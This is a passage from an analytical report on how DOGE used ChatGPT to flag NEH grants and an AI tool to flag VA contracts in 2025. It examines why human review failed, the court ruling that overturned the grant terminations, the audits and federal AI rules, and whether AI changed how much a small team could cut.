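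Whether staff could stop a cut depended on who they were. Records described by Fahrenthold and colleagues show that employees objected to many of the cuts on DOGE's original list because the contracts paid for vital operations, but VA leaders approved the cuts anyway. The leaders stopped only after Steven Lieberman, the acting head of the health system, emailed senior officials. His email may not have been the only cause. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King wrote in a Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee letter that the list had leaked to Congress and the press, and that the department paused some cancellations once their true content was exposed. The senators opposed the cuts and had an interest in crediting outside scrutiny. The two explanations are compatible, though, and in either case the objections of the employees who knew the contracts best had not been enough to stop the cuts.

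*VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the inspector general found staff had generally followed the rules for terminating contracts. This is weak evidence that they ended the right ones, since an official can follow every rule on terminations for convenience and still cancel something a hospital needs.

### Who checked Lavingia's list

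Lavingia's claim that no contract ended "without human review" is about a stage he did not control. After he handed over the list, even many VA employees could not see who made the final decisions. He had published his code by the end of March, so the employees he dealt with could easily have learned that a language model wrote the labels. Nobody has shown whether the officials who approved the terminations knew this.

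The VA held the contracts, so its reviewers could have read them. According to Lavingia, staff corrected the wrong dollar values, so someone must have compared at least part of the list with better data. This is the only reported case of VA reviewers catching the tool's errors, and it involved figures that anyone could look up. There is no similar account of an employee reading a flagged contract and reversing the "munchable" label.

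How long the reviewers had is unknown, but they were already overloaded. The inspector general counted at least 47 orders between February and June to justify, terminate, pause or reinstate contracts. DOGE and GSA also sent follow-up emails. The lists arrived in inconsistent formats and sometimes included the same contract twice, and the VA had no database to track all this until April.

Staff probably had more power to refuse by then than in February. Lavingia complained that nobody seemed to listen when he proposed his cuts. Ignoring a bad list prevents harm, but it is not the same as reviewing the list, because any wasteful contracts the tool might have found would have gone unexamined too.

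The number of contracts that weren't terminated doesn't show how well the review worked. The VA terminated only about a fifth of the contract actions that the inspector general examined, but reviewers did not necessarily prevent the termination of most of the rest. About 1,300 of the actions on one list the VA sent to Congress were orders for items such as surgical implants and wheelchair ramps, or for services such as nursing-home care, that had reached their normal end, so nobody had needed to step in.

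Blumenthal and King wrote that the use of AI had cut out "meaningful input from VA career experts", which goes further than this evidence allows. The ProPublica reporting they cited shows hurried review before the tool existed and an opaque process afterward, but not that the tool replaced a review that would otherwise have taken place. The senators also asked the inspector general to establish when and how far career experts had been involved.

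### Two readers at the humanities endowment

Fox and Cavanaugh were the reviewers with the most power. They knew where the labels came from, set their own pace and could take any grant off the list. Cavanaugh described the flags as his and Fox's judgment. Neither man had opened the applications. Cavanaugh said this was because the short descriptions in the spreadsheet were thorough enough.

They also lacked the background to fill in what the descriptions left out. McMahon noted that both men were in their twenties and had never worked in government, administered grants or judged a humanities project. Normally, when the NEH awarded a grant, outside scholars reviewed the application, staff made a recommendation, and the National Council on the Humanities, a body of private citizens with expertise in the field, advised the chair. Wolfson testified that chairs followed the council's advice more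 than 90 percent of the time.

Some labels looked odd even to someone who had not read the grant application. One grant that ChatGPT labeled DEI supported a study of the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. Its description covered surveillance, detention and restrictions on religion. McMahon pointed out that the first Trump administration had condemned this persecution, so a reader with some knowledge of the president's foreign policy would have had reason to question the label.

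Fox and Cavanaugh may not have seen the label as a mistake, since it fit Fox's broad definition of DEI. They were also looking for grants to cancel, so they had little reason to search for errors that would shorten the list. Even with plenty of time, a second reader is a weak check if they want the same result as the person who wrote the prompt.

### What happened when McDonald objected

McDonald, the acting chairman, had helped to mark hundreds of grants for termination before DOGE used ChatGPT, and he testified that the aim was to "start afresh" with "a clean slate". He objected to specific reasons given for specific grants, not to the cuts themselves.

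Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written those reasons, and he testified that he did not know. He also testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate. If he had known, he could have asked what prompt Fox had used and learned that it did not define DEI. Even without knowing this, he could see from the text that some of the reasons did not support the label.

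Fox sent McDonald about 440 grants to review on Friday, March 28, and the first termination notices went out the following Tuesday. On Monday, Fox wrote to McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". He added that he and Cavanaugh would "prefer that you remain on our side", and asked McDonald to let them know if he was no longer interested. Cavanaugh later admitted under oath that no such pressure had come from the White House, the wider Executive Office of the President or its budget office. He called the message a "time pressure tactic".

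Cavanaugh said DOGE moved quickly so that government employees could not drag their feet. A new administration has some reason to worry about this, since officials who dislike a policy can delay it by asking for another review. But there was little reason to suspect McDonald, who headed the agency, shared the administration's general aim, and was doing a review that Fox had asked for. The whole process had taken two or three weeks, which Cavanaugh considered too long.

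On April 1 McDonald wrote to Fox that there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding" where the stated reason itself showed no connection to DEI. He conceded in the same email, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh turned him down. The government argued in court that McDonald had made the final decision, but his successor, Wolfson, found that "hard to reconcile" with the email. McMahon rejected the government's argument and ruled that DOGE had acted without authority.

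Other NEH officials had described events in the same way at the time. In an email listed by ACLS, Bobley, the chief information officer, apologized to a group of grantees whose award DOGE had canceled and wrote that "NEH staff, like myself, didn't realize it was happening". Christopher Thornton, who ran the research division, wrote of other terminated fellowships that "this was not an agency decision".

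A scholar who received one of the notices would naturally have assumed that the head of the NEH had considered the grant and decided against it. Each notice ended with McDonald's name after "/s/", the usual mark of an electronic signature. McDonald testified that he had not typed it and presumed that DOGE staff had. DOGE staff had drafted the letters, and Fox sent them from an address outside the agency. McDonald's part was to let them use his name. On April 3 Fox told him that 1,208 of the 1,220 notices to organizations had been delivered.

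McDonald first had a proper chance to examine individual labels in January 2026, when the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned him. ChatGPT had labeled a project to digitize African American newspapers from Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area as DEI because it "contributes to inclusivity by preserving and sharing underrepresented voices". McDonald did not agree that this made it DEI. He also found no DEI component in ChatGPT's reason for labeling a project that would have connected humanities courses with students' careers at small and mid-sized institutions. The lawyers had picked these examples to make the labels look bad, but his answers suggest that he could have caught many errors in March if doing so had affected the outcome.

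### Automation bias

Research on human review of AI has concentrated on a different problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of resulting error. People can act on bad advice, for example by cancelling a needed contract because a tool flagged it, or miss a problem because the tool did not flag it.

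The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on AI risks, gives two explanations: people overlook signs that the system is wrong, or they assume its judgment is better than theirs. Language models may make this worse, because a fluent explanation makes the advice more believable, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes. DOGE's tools attached a written reason to each label, so a reviewer saw what looked like a considered opinion.

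The safety report describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data using suggestions marked as AI-generated, some of which were wrong. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a more favorable view of AI. Checking a "munchable" label could mean finding and reading a long contract, while accepting it took no work.

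But people also distrust machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the United States Military Academy at West Point with members of the general public. Participants followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0 percent of cases in one group and 3.9 percent in the other. Both groups were significantly more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

Expertise may explain some of the variation between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence was much weaker or absent. That is encouraging for a department whose contracting staff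 review their own contracts, but less so for Fox and Cavanaugh, who were new to the subject.

VA staff may have deferred to Lavingia's tool in some cases, but his complaint that they ignored him suggests distrust. Fox and Cavanaugh might have deferred to ChatGPT or just liked its answers, and their testimony does not show which. McDonald clearly did not defer. He read the reasons and disagreed but did not prevail, so training him to be more skeptical of AI would not have changed the outcome.

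### What a working review would have needed

Someone with authority could have caught the easiest errors just by reading the output. Comparing ChatGPT's reason for the flap-book grant with the grant's description would have taken under a minute. At five minutes each, the 440 grants on McDonald's list would have taken one person about 37 hours, or roughly a working week. Lavingia's list would have taken longer to review because a reviewer had to open the contracts. At half an hour each, 2,000 flagged contracts would have taken 1,000 hours, or a week's work for 25 people.

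Checking some contracts would have required a phone call. The model's entry for the ceiling lifts was blank, so nobody could tell from it whether hospitals needed them, but the staff who used the lifts could have answered at once. For the internet contracts, the model's label was defensible under the prompt's standard, so a reviewer needed permission to challenge that standard as well as the label.

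The order of the steps also matters. *Trusting the Tool* summarizes research in which people relied less on a machine's bad advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. The NEH had followed this order by accident. Its staff had already cleared every grant that Fox put through ChatGPT, so every "Yes" contradicted the judgment of people who knew the field. Fox could have used ChatGPT to find grants worth a second look and sent those back to the staff with the applications. Instead, he replaced the staff's judgment with the model's answers.

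A review also needs a safe default for anything the reviewers don't reach. If contracts had stayed in force until someone who understood the work approved ending them, a missed deadline in February would have meant the VA missed a few more days of possible savings. Under the orders the staff described, a missed deadline could leave a hospital without a service. At the NEH, the same default would have kept funding the grants McDonald wanted to spare until DOGE answered his objections. It would have protected them permanently only if whoever settled the dispute had to show that each grant met the stated ground for cancellation. But Fox and Cavanaugh had already widened that ground to include almost anything they considered wasteful.

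## Did courts, auditors and federal AI rules catch the problem?

After Fox and Cavanaugh rejected McDonald's objections, nobody inside the NEH could stop the terminations. A lawsuit was the only outside check that both exposed their use of ChatGPT and overturned the terminations, which it did thirteen months after the notices went out. Auditors and inspectors found rushed reviews and wrong figures elsewhere in DOGE's work, mostly more than a year later. Federal AI rules already required testing before some uses of this kind, but there is no sign that anyone applied them to either tool.

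### How the use of ChatGPT came to light

ACLS and two other scholarly associations sued on May 1, 2025, four weeks after the last termination notices. The Authors Guild and seven grantees sued on May 12, and McMahon combined the two cases on May 14. The plaintiffs had no way to know that ChatGPT had been used, because the notices did not mention it and even McDonald was unaware of its use.

On July 25 McMahon granted a preliminary injunction, which suspended the terminations and barred the government from giving the money to anyone else until the case was decided. She had not yet seen any evidence about ChatGPT, but she thought the plaintiffs would probably win on free speech because the government had targeted grants for their viewpoints and their link to the Biden administration. She did not yet think they were likely to prove that DOGE had acted without authority. The documents that changed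 her mind about DOGE's authority emerged later, along with the evidence about ChatGPT.

A court reviewing an agency's decision normally works from the administrative record, the documents the agency had before it when it decided. The agency cannot defend itself with reasons it thought of afterward. If a document is missing from the record, the court may not see the real reason for the decision. The government first produced 27 documents, all from the NEH. They did not identify the criteria for choosing grants or the people who applied those criteria, and they did not mention keyword searches or AI.

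The government insisted it did not have to look further. It allegedly refused to search DOGE's records at all, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case and its docket. A government shutdown then paused the lawsuit in October 2025. On December 18, the court ordered the government to complete the record and allowed the plaintiffs to seek documents from everyone involved in the decisions.

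The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, so the original 27 were less than 1 percent of the total. The new material included the first evidence of Fox's word list and his use of ChatGPT. McMahon concluded that the government had misrepresented the first set as complete and had not searched for documents in good faith. The government missed a deadline even after the December order. On February 13, 2026, she gave it until the following Monday, holiday or not, to produce the documents.

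On March 6 the scholarly associations asked for a final judgment and published many of the exhibits. Four days later the government asked the court to have videos of its witnesses' testimony removed from the internet. McMahon told the plaintiffs to withdraw the videos, then allowed them back on March 23. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she reasoned that the videos concerned the official conduct of public officials and that the government had not identified a specific, serious harm. She issued her final ruling on May 7.

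Some of the evidence had disappeared by then. McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had all used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. The plaintiffs asked for penalties, but McMahon refused because they had not proved that anyone deleted messages to keep them out of the case, and they had won without that evidence. The plaintiffs could prove that Fox used ChatGPT largely because he had kept the prompt and the answers in a spreadsheet. If he had saved only the names of the flagged grants, they might never have learned how he chose them.

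### DOGE's lack of authority

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. One was that DOGE had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers, because it had no authority over the grants. Congress gave the power to award NEH grants to the agency's chair, who must take the advice of the National Council on the Humanities. The law also describes what the chair may do when a grantee fails to fulfill a grant's purpose, and it gives DOGE no role in awarding grants or dealing with such failures.

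Trump's executive orders did not help the government, since a president cannot use an order to reassign a power that Congress gave to a specific official. The orders only directed DOGE teams to advise agency heads, who would make the decisions.

In a separate case about whether DOGE must release its records under the Freedom of Information Act, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". That argument helped keep DOGE's records private, but it left Fox and Cavanaugh with no legal basis for overruling the acting head of an agency. The government could defend the terminations only by claiming that McDonald had made the decisions, and the emails contradicted this.

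This part of the ruling does not depend on AI and would apply even if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application themselves. It would also do little to stop an agency head with the power to end grants from approving a list written by ChatGPT. At the VA, for example, contracting officials had the authority to end contracts for convenience, so a contractor could not win on this ground just by showing that DOGE had suggested the cut.

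### Free speech and mistaken labels

The second ground was the First Amendment. The government may choose its own message, and Congress may decide which activities to fund. But when a program supports private speech, officials may not withdraw the money because they dislike the speaker's viewpoint. McMahon found that NEH grants support private speech. Grantees can own the copyright in their work, and the NEH's terms include a disclaimer that the views expressed are not necessarily the agency's.

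The government cited earlier cases in which the Supreme Court had upheld conditions on public money. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), for example, the court allowed rules that kept a federal family-planning program from funding abortion. McMahon answered that Congress had written that restriction into law. By contrast, Congress had told the NEH to pay particular attention to scholars and institutions that had "traditionally been underrepresented".

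Holders of grants that ChatGPT had mislabeled had expressed no view on DEI, but this did not weaken their claims, which depended on the government's motive. McMahon cited *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), in which the Supreme Court ruled for a police officer whose superiors had demoted him because they mistakenly believed he supported a candidate for mayor. The same reasoning protected a whaling museum that ChatGPT flagged because its new exhibit would be "inclusive", and an edition of ancient Roman laws, flagged because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law".

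The plaintiffs therefore did not need to show which of the 1,057 labels were wrong. The government argued that the case could not proceed as a class action, on behalf of all the grantees, because someone would have to examine each grant to see whether it really involved DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh had canceled the grants without doing this. McMahon called the government's argument "particularly specious" and certified the class.

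The holders of grants without a DEI label, a separate group, won because DOGE had treated their grants as suspect for having been awarded under Biden, and the First Amendment also protects political association. A "No" from ChatGPT on whether a grant involved DEI had done little to save it in 2025 and made little difference to the outcome in court.

The free-speech ruling is strongest where DOGE's statements show a motive. In May 2025 DOGE wrote on X that future NEH grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". Whether every DEI label identified a viewpoint is more debatable. A study of a massacre may not express a particular viewpoint, and officials generally have more freedom to choose among subjects than among opinions. McMahon followed a federal appeals court in treating DEI as the viewpoint that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable. That definition fits a diversity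 training program well, but it fits some of the histories less well.

### Discrimination by race, sex and religion

The third ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination. When the government classifies by race, it must show that it has a compelling reason and that its method closely fits that reason. McMahon found that DOGE had classified grants by race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation. She relied on Fox's word list and hundreds of ChatGPT's written explanations.

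Two grants about veterans illustrate the problem. One would have paid for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences from the Second World War to Afghanistan. ChatGPT labeled it DEI because it would "uplift and recognize" those veterans. The other was for discussions of literature about war, with separate forums for veterans and serving troops and for people in West Texas. ChatGPT classified the project as not DEI because it "focuses on veterans". Ethnicity is the obvious explanation for the different results, although the descriptions also differed in other ways. When asked, Fox said he had not done anything to keep ChatGPT from discriminating by race when it identified DEI.

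The government said it had not classified anyone by a protected characteristic, so it needed only a rational reason for the terminations, such as rewarding merit or cutting waste. McMahon replied that the terminations would fail even that easier test. A person's race does not show whether a history about them is good or wasteful, and DOGE had not compared the merit of any grants.

An appeals court might find McMahon's reasoning on race less convincing than the ruling on DOGE's authority. DOGE sorted projects by the people they were about, and the scholars who held the grants could be of any race. McMahon treated this sorting as racial classification without separately analyzing the grantees' race. If a higher court disagreed with her on this point, the government would still face the free-speech problem.

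McMahon wrote that ChatGPT's stated reasons made clear that it had classified hundreds of grants solely because of a protected trait. A model's stated reasons cannot establish why it made a classification, but that matters less in law. Fox copied the reasons into the lists used to choose grants for termination and endorsed several of them under oath, so they became DOGE's stated reasons regardless of what had happened inside the model.

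Fox's request for a brief explanation probably made the case easier to win. Answers of only "Yes" or "No" could have been just as discriminatory but would have left far less evidence. Without an explicit classification, plaintiffs usually have to prove that officials intended to discriminate, which is much harder.

### The claim that ChatGPT was responsible

McMahon compared the government's attempt to blame ChatGPT for any sorting by viewpoint to the excuse of a character played by the comedian Flip Wilson, who said that the devil made her do it. The judge also compared the government to lawyers who file briefs citing cases that an AI model invented. Courts punish those lawyers even if they blame the software.

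McMahon reasoned that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument" and that DOGE had adopted its answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", which might have helped the government's case if he had then judged them for himself. But neither he nor the government could name a grant he had kept after reading ChatGPT's reason and disagreeing with it. McMahon then stated more generally that once the government adopts an AI system's classifications in its official actions, they are the government's own for constitutional purposes.

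If the government were not responsible for decisions it based on AI, an agency forbidden to discriminate could buy a model that discriminated and act on its output, and nobody would be answerable. Careful human review can affect whether a decision is discriminatory, but it would not shift responsibility to the model, because the reviewer is also a government official. The ruling came from a trial judge, so it does not bind other courts, though they may find her reasoning persuasive.

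The ruling does not forbid agencies to use language models. It also leaves open the question most relevant to ChatGPT, which is whether an agency may cancel a grant based on a short description, an undefined term and a 120-character answer. A court would ordinarily test that under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on how agencies make decisions, by asking whether officials considered the relevant facts and gave a satisfactory explanation. McMahon did not decide the claims under that act because recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that she could hear them.

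### What the judgment could restore

McMahon declared the terminations unlawful. She ordered the government to withdraw the notices and tell every affected grantee about the ruling, and she barred it from ending the same grants again on similar grounds. She did not order it to pay anyone. Claims for money owed under a government contract generally belong in a specialized court, the Court of Federal Claims, and the government argued that the whole case belonged there too. That court cannot hear First Amendment claims like these or issue an injunction, so in her view the grantees would have had nowhere to bring their constitutional case if she had accepted the argument.

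The judgment is probably most vulnerable on appeal over whether the trial court had the power to hear the case. In 2025 the Supreme Court issued two emergency orders that limited trial courts' power over canceled grants. In the second, Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote and concluded that a trial court probably could not hear challenges to terminated medical research grants. Judge McMahon distinguished both cases because they arose under the Administrative Procedure Act, whereas hers rested on the Constitution and DOGE's lack of authority. Several other trial courts have made the same distinction, but the Supreme Court has not yet ruled on it in a fully argued case.

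The government had sixty days to appeal. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) describes only the plaintiffs' appeal. McMahon had dismissed their claims over the closing of NEH programs and the loss of staff, and a federal appeals court was due to hear arguments on those claims on May 29, 2026. Her judgment therefore restored the grants' legal standing but did not bring back the staff who had run the programs. A separate case in Oregon concerns grants to state humanities councils.

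For some grantees, the judgment came too late to restore what they had planned. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, had a $60,000 grant for a book about the 1962 theft of antiquities from a temple. She said the NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job. The grant was to run from May 1, 2025, to April 30, 2026, and the judgment came a week after it was due to end. Lee Jasperse, a teaching fellow at the University of Chicago, lost a fellowship at the Massachusetts Historical Society that depended on NEH money.

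The July 2025 injunction may have mattered as much as the final judgment. It came less than four months after the notices and stopped the NEH from giving the money to others while the case continued. Without it, the grantees could have won in 2026 with no money left to restore.

### The ruling on employee records

In June 2025 Judge Denise Cote found that unions challenging DOGE's access to OPM's records were likely to succeed. In October 2026 a federal court ruled that OPM had unlawfully shared employees' records with DOGE. Both rulings concerned access to the records, and neither established that anyone had run them through a language model.

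Access still matters for AI use because a model can sort only the text someone gives it. If a court blocks access early enough, neither a model nor a person can go on to use the data. A ruling twenty months later can stop further access and perhaps force the deletion of copies, but it cannot undo what officials have already learned from the records, and it does not show what they did with them.

The employees' lawsuit over the mass email system came closer to that question but ended without an answer, because the employees had not shown a concrete injury. Showing injury is especially hard for people who suspect that an algorithm has judged them. They need evidence of harm before a court will hear their case, but they can often get that evidence only through a court's power to demand documents. The NEH grantees did not have this problem, since each had a letter canceling a grant.

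### What inspectors and auditors examined

Senators Blumenthal and King asked the VA's inspector general to investigate after ProPublica published its findings on the contract tool in June 2025. In a September 2026 report, the inspector general counted the terminations, documented the rushed deadlines and corrected the value of the canceled contracts, which the VA had overstated by a factor of about 110.

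These findings explain much of why human review failed, but they do not establish what happened to Lavingia's list. An inspector general can demand an agency's documents and recommend changes but cannot reinstate a contract. A hospital that lost a service in spring 2025 would have had to go without it or find a replacement long before the report appeared.

GAO's audit of DOGE's Wall of Receipts checked whether the listed contracts had really ended, and found no matching termination in a procurement database for nearly one in five. This kind of check can't show why a contract was chosen, or whether a language model, a keyword search or a contracting officer chose it.

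The audit of Homeland Security looked more closely at how officials made decisions, but it did not test an AI tool. The department's own offices had sorted those contracts. GAO pointed out that Trump's order did not define "equity-related," and Fox's prompt did not define "DEI" either.

GAO could report to Congress and make recommendations but could not order DOGE to correct its list, and DOGE did not answer its questions. OPM's inspector general had also met resistance when auditing the email system. The lawsuit over the humanities grants succeeded where these inquiries struggled mainly because a judge could order the government to hand over documents and make Fox and Cavanaugh testify under oath.

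The VA made the fastest correction, far faster than any court or auditor, when it halted its first round of contract cuts the morning after announcing it. The head of its health system had objected and knew what the contracts paid for, and the contracts had not yet ended.

### The AI rules already in force

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its March 2024 memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), still applied in March 2025. Trump had revoked the Biden order behind it and told OMB to revise the memorandum, but OMB did not replace it until April 3, the day Fox finished sending the termination notices. The old rules therefore covered the choice of grants, nearly all of the notices, and Lavingia's first two weeks at the VA.

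M-24-10 set stricter requirements for AI that could affect people's rights or safety. It classed an AI system as "rights-impacting" if the system's output was a principal basis for a decision that significantly affected a particular person's or organization's civil rights, civil liberties or access to important government services. The rights it listed included freedom of speech and protection from discrimination.

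Fox's use of ChatGPT very probably met that test, since each answer concerned a single grant that supported somebody's speech. McMahon found that Fox and Cavanaugh had adopted ChatGPT's reasons wholesale, and about 440 active grants were on the March list of DEI cancellations only because of its answers. Both facts weaken an argument the government could have made, that ChatGPT was not a principal basis for the decisions because Fox and Cavanaugh canceled most of the unlabeled grants too.

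It is less clear whether the rules covered the VA tool. If officials used its labels as a rough first sort and then judged each contract for themselves, as the department maintained, the output was arguably not a principal basis for any decision. If they relied on the labels, some contracts would have raised safety questions, including the one for maintaining ceiling lifts. The rules would have applied more clearly to the reported plans for federal employees, because M-24-10 presumed that AI was rights-impacting when agencies used it to decide on dismissals or to monitor people at work.

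Before using AI in these ways, agencies had to assess the likely effects, test the system under realistic conditions and have someone outside the project evaluate it. They could seek a waiver but had to record it. A realistic test of Fox's prompt would have required a set of grants with known correct answers, and someone would have had to decide what DEI meant before writing those answers. At the VA, a test on a few dozen contracts would probably have revealed the blank results and the repeated value of $34 million.

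The rules also called for agencies to tell people, where practicable, when AI had contributed to a decision against them. The NEH notices did not do so. The rules made each agency responsible for the AI it used, which depended on its leaders knowing about it, but two visitors from DOGE had taken over the NEH's decisions and McDonald did not know that there was anything to disclose.

The replacement, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, or M-25-21, combined the two risk categories into one called "high-impact" AI. It kept a similar test, based on whether the output was a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. It also kept the requirements for testing, an impact assessment and human oversight, but gave agencies a year to put them in place. An engineer could build a tool in two days, use it for a few weeks and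 stop using it before that year was over.

Neither memorandum played a visible part in correcting the NEH decisions. The plaintiffs won under the Constitution and the NEH's founding law, and McMahon did not mention OMB's AI rules in her 143-page ruling. To rely on them, she would have had to decide whether they applied to DOGE. The government had been inconsistent about whether DOGE was an agency, and another judge had remarked that DOGE was "not an agency when it is burdensome but an agency when it is convenient".

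Agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses each year. The 2024 inventories came out before DOGE existed, and the next round was not due until after DOGE had finished with the NEH grants and Lavingia had left the VA. An annual list is poorly suited to tracking a prompt that someone uses for a week, though it is reasonable for software that an agency runs for years.

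## Did AI change how much a small team could do?

Federal agencies cancelled thousands of grants in 2025 without any known help from a language model. They chose which grants to cut using keyword searches, lists from politicians and, at the Department of Energy, the result of the 2024 presidential election. These cuts are the best guide to what DOGE could have done at the NEH and the VA without AI, and they suggest that it could have cancelled about as much. Even so, several writers see DOGE as an early warning that AI could let a few people run a government without the cooperation of its officials.

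### Lists at the National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds university research and science education. DOGE staff started working there on April 14, 2025, according to Nextgov's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025), and the first round of cuts that month was worth about $328 million. By May 21, the agency had ended 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*. DOGE cancelled fewer grants at the NEH, worth less than a tenth as much in total. In 2025, NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) ended or froze more than 3,800 grants, according to Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025*.

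Much of the sorting predated DOGE. In October 2024 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas published a report accusing the Biden administration of politicizing science. Republican committee staff had searched the descriptions of all NSF grants for projects that began between January 2021 and April 2024 and flagged 3,483 as promoting DEI or "neo-Marxist perspectives". ProPublica found that the staff had tried to allow for different uses of their keywords but had not read every grant. Cruz said the flagged grants made up just over a tenth of those awarded under Biden, so a few people with a list of keywords had sorted more than 30,000 grants.

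The list contained errors typical of keyword searches. Its hundreds of keywords included "ally", "institutional", "historically" and "traumatic". One flagged grant had helped middle-school students broadcast the 2024 solar eclipse to children outside its path, according to WBHM's *Sen. Ted Cruz's list of 'woke' science*. *Defending Hidden Figures*, by Democratic staff on the House science committee, called the report technically flawed and its writers unable to interpret scientific terms.

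NSF later told a court that it had taken its search terms from Cruz's report. When Education Week (2025) published an article on the cuts, slightly more than half of the grants NSF had ended were on his list. If that share also held for the 1,752 grants, the agency had cancelled about 900 of the 3,483 that Cruz named, or roughly a quarter. Some of the others had probably expired, but officials must also have chosen among those still active and found several hundred more to cancel that were not on his list.

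Messages released in October 2026 show two of the other sources. Democracy Forward, a legal group that has often sued the administration, obtained the messages under the Freedom of Information Act, and FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) describes them. Most of the messages are by or about Zachary Terrell, who arrived at NSF around April 2025 with several other DOGE affiliates. He used a list of grants from the office of Florida's governor and recommended ending awards from programs Congress had required. On May 19 he wrote that the White House had just sent him "a list of misinformation related grants that should be terminated".

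In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told Congress that the White House was not involved in deciding which proposals NSF funds. Representative George Whitesides, a Democrat who had questioned him, said the messages showed that Kratsios had tried to mislead Congress. A White House spokesperson replied that Kratsios spoke for his own office, and that DOGE had given agencies guidance in line with Trump's order on DEI. Kratsios's and Terrell's statements could both be true if Kratsios meant only new proposals and Terrell meant only existing grants. Either way, the White House helped choose which grants to cut.

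Nobody has traced any of these lists to a language model. The released copy of Terrell's message omits the White House list, so it remains possible that whoever compiled that list used one. But Terrell needed only the list and enough authority to get NSF to act on it.

### Keyword searches and an election map

More evidence about cuts made without AI comes from *Thakur v. Trump*, a lawsuit that University of California researchers filed in June 2025. In an agreed set of facts, NSF, NIH, the NEH and the departments of Defense and Transportation admitted that they chose to cut grants that "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration". The admission appears in *Thakur v. Trump Litigation*, a summary by the researchers' lawyers at Farella Braun + Martel.

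Four of those agencies told the court they had used keyword lists and had not assessed each grant individually, according to Higher Ed Dive. The Defense Department's list covered climate and energy as well as DEI, with terms such as "pollution control" and "decarbonization". NIH flagged a study of gestational diabetes among Asian Americans for the phrase "health equality". It also ended dozens of grants because they carried a diversity supplement (extra money for researchers from underrepresented groups), which it could identify from a database field alone.

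A keyword match is easy to challenge only if the agency discloses it, and NSF and the NEH did not tell the court which keyword had led to each termination. NIH identified the keyword in some cases. Higher Ed Dive's account of the NEH's explanation mentions only keywords, although the New York case had established that Fox also used ChatGPT.

The Department of Energy used the simplest method of choosing which grants to cut. It admitted that in October 2025 it ended 283 grants in states that had voted for Kamala Harris and spared 340 in states that had voted for Trump, "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state". The quotation comes from Chambers' *UC Researcher Plaintiffs File for Class Certification and Summary Judgment*, an announcement from the researchers' side. An official could have made that selection in minutes with a spreadsheet and a map, without reading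 any grants.

The NEH and the VA also had alternatives to AI. Fox had searched for keywords, and Cavanaugh had listed the remaining Biden-era grants, before either had ChatGPT's answers. At the VA, DOGE picked more than 870 contracts weeks before Lavingia wrote his program. The people making the lists already had faster and cruder ways to reach a similar total, though the final lists might have differed without AI.

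### How much work the models saved

At the NEH, ChatGPT saved very little reading. Fox put 1,162 short descriptions through it. Reading them at one minute each would have taken one person about 19 hours, so he and Cavanaugh could have finished in two days. Cavanaugh testified that they read the descriptions anyway. NSF, apparently without a model, ended more than 1,700 grants within about five weeks of DOGE's arrival, while the NEH cuts took three weeks. The comparison is rough because NSF is a much larger agency, but it does not suggest that ChatGPT greatly increased the pace.

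Reading the VA's 90,000 contracts, by contrast, would take 15,000 hours at ten minutes each. To finish in the eleven days between Lavingia's arrival and the deadline, about 170 people would have had to work eight hours every day. No small team could have done that, but a program could at least send the first pages of each contract to a model. The model therefore offered by far the larger saving of time at the VA, but nobody has shown that it changed any decision there.

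Lavingia doubted that even a program could meet the thirty-day deadline. "Unless you write some code," he told ProPublica. "But even then it's not really possible." If he was right, the tool produced a label and a justification for every contract, which looked like a proper review but wasn't one. That may have been more dangerous than having no tool, because without one DOGE would have had to ask for more time or admit that nobody had reviewed most of the contracts.

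The models' most distinctive contribution was the written reasons. ChatGPT wrote a sentence about each of the 1,162 grants, whereas a keyword search gives only a match and an election map gives only a state. Writing those sentences by hand would have been tedious, and a humanities scholar might have refused to explain why a history of plastics was DEI.

In 2025, however, agencies mostly sent form letters instead of giving individual reasons. Fox did the same, leaving ChatGPT's reasons out of his notices. The University of California researchers then won two preliminary injunctions against terminations by form letter. To avoid such a defeat, an agency could use a model to write a different explanation for each grantee, even if nobody had considered the grants. Judges and grantees would find that harder to spot than a thousand identical letters. The NEH records contain ChatGPT's reasons, which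 could have been used this way, but DOGE never did so.

### Other reported uses of AI

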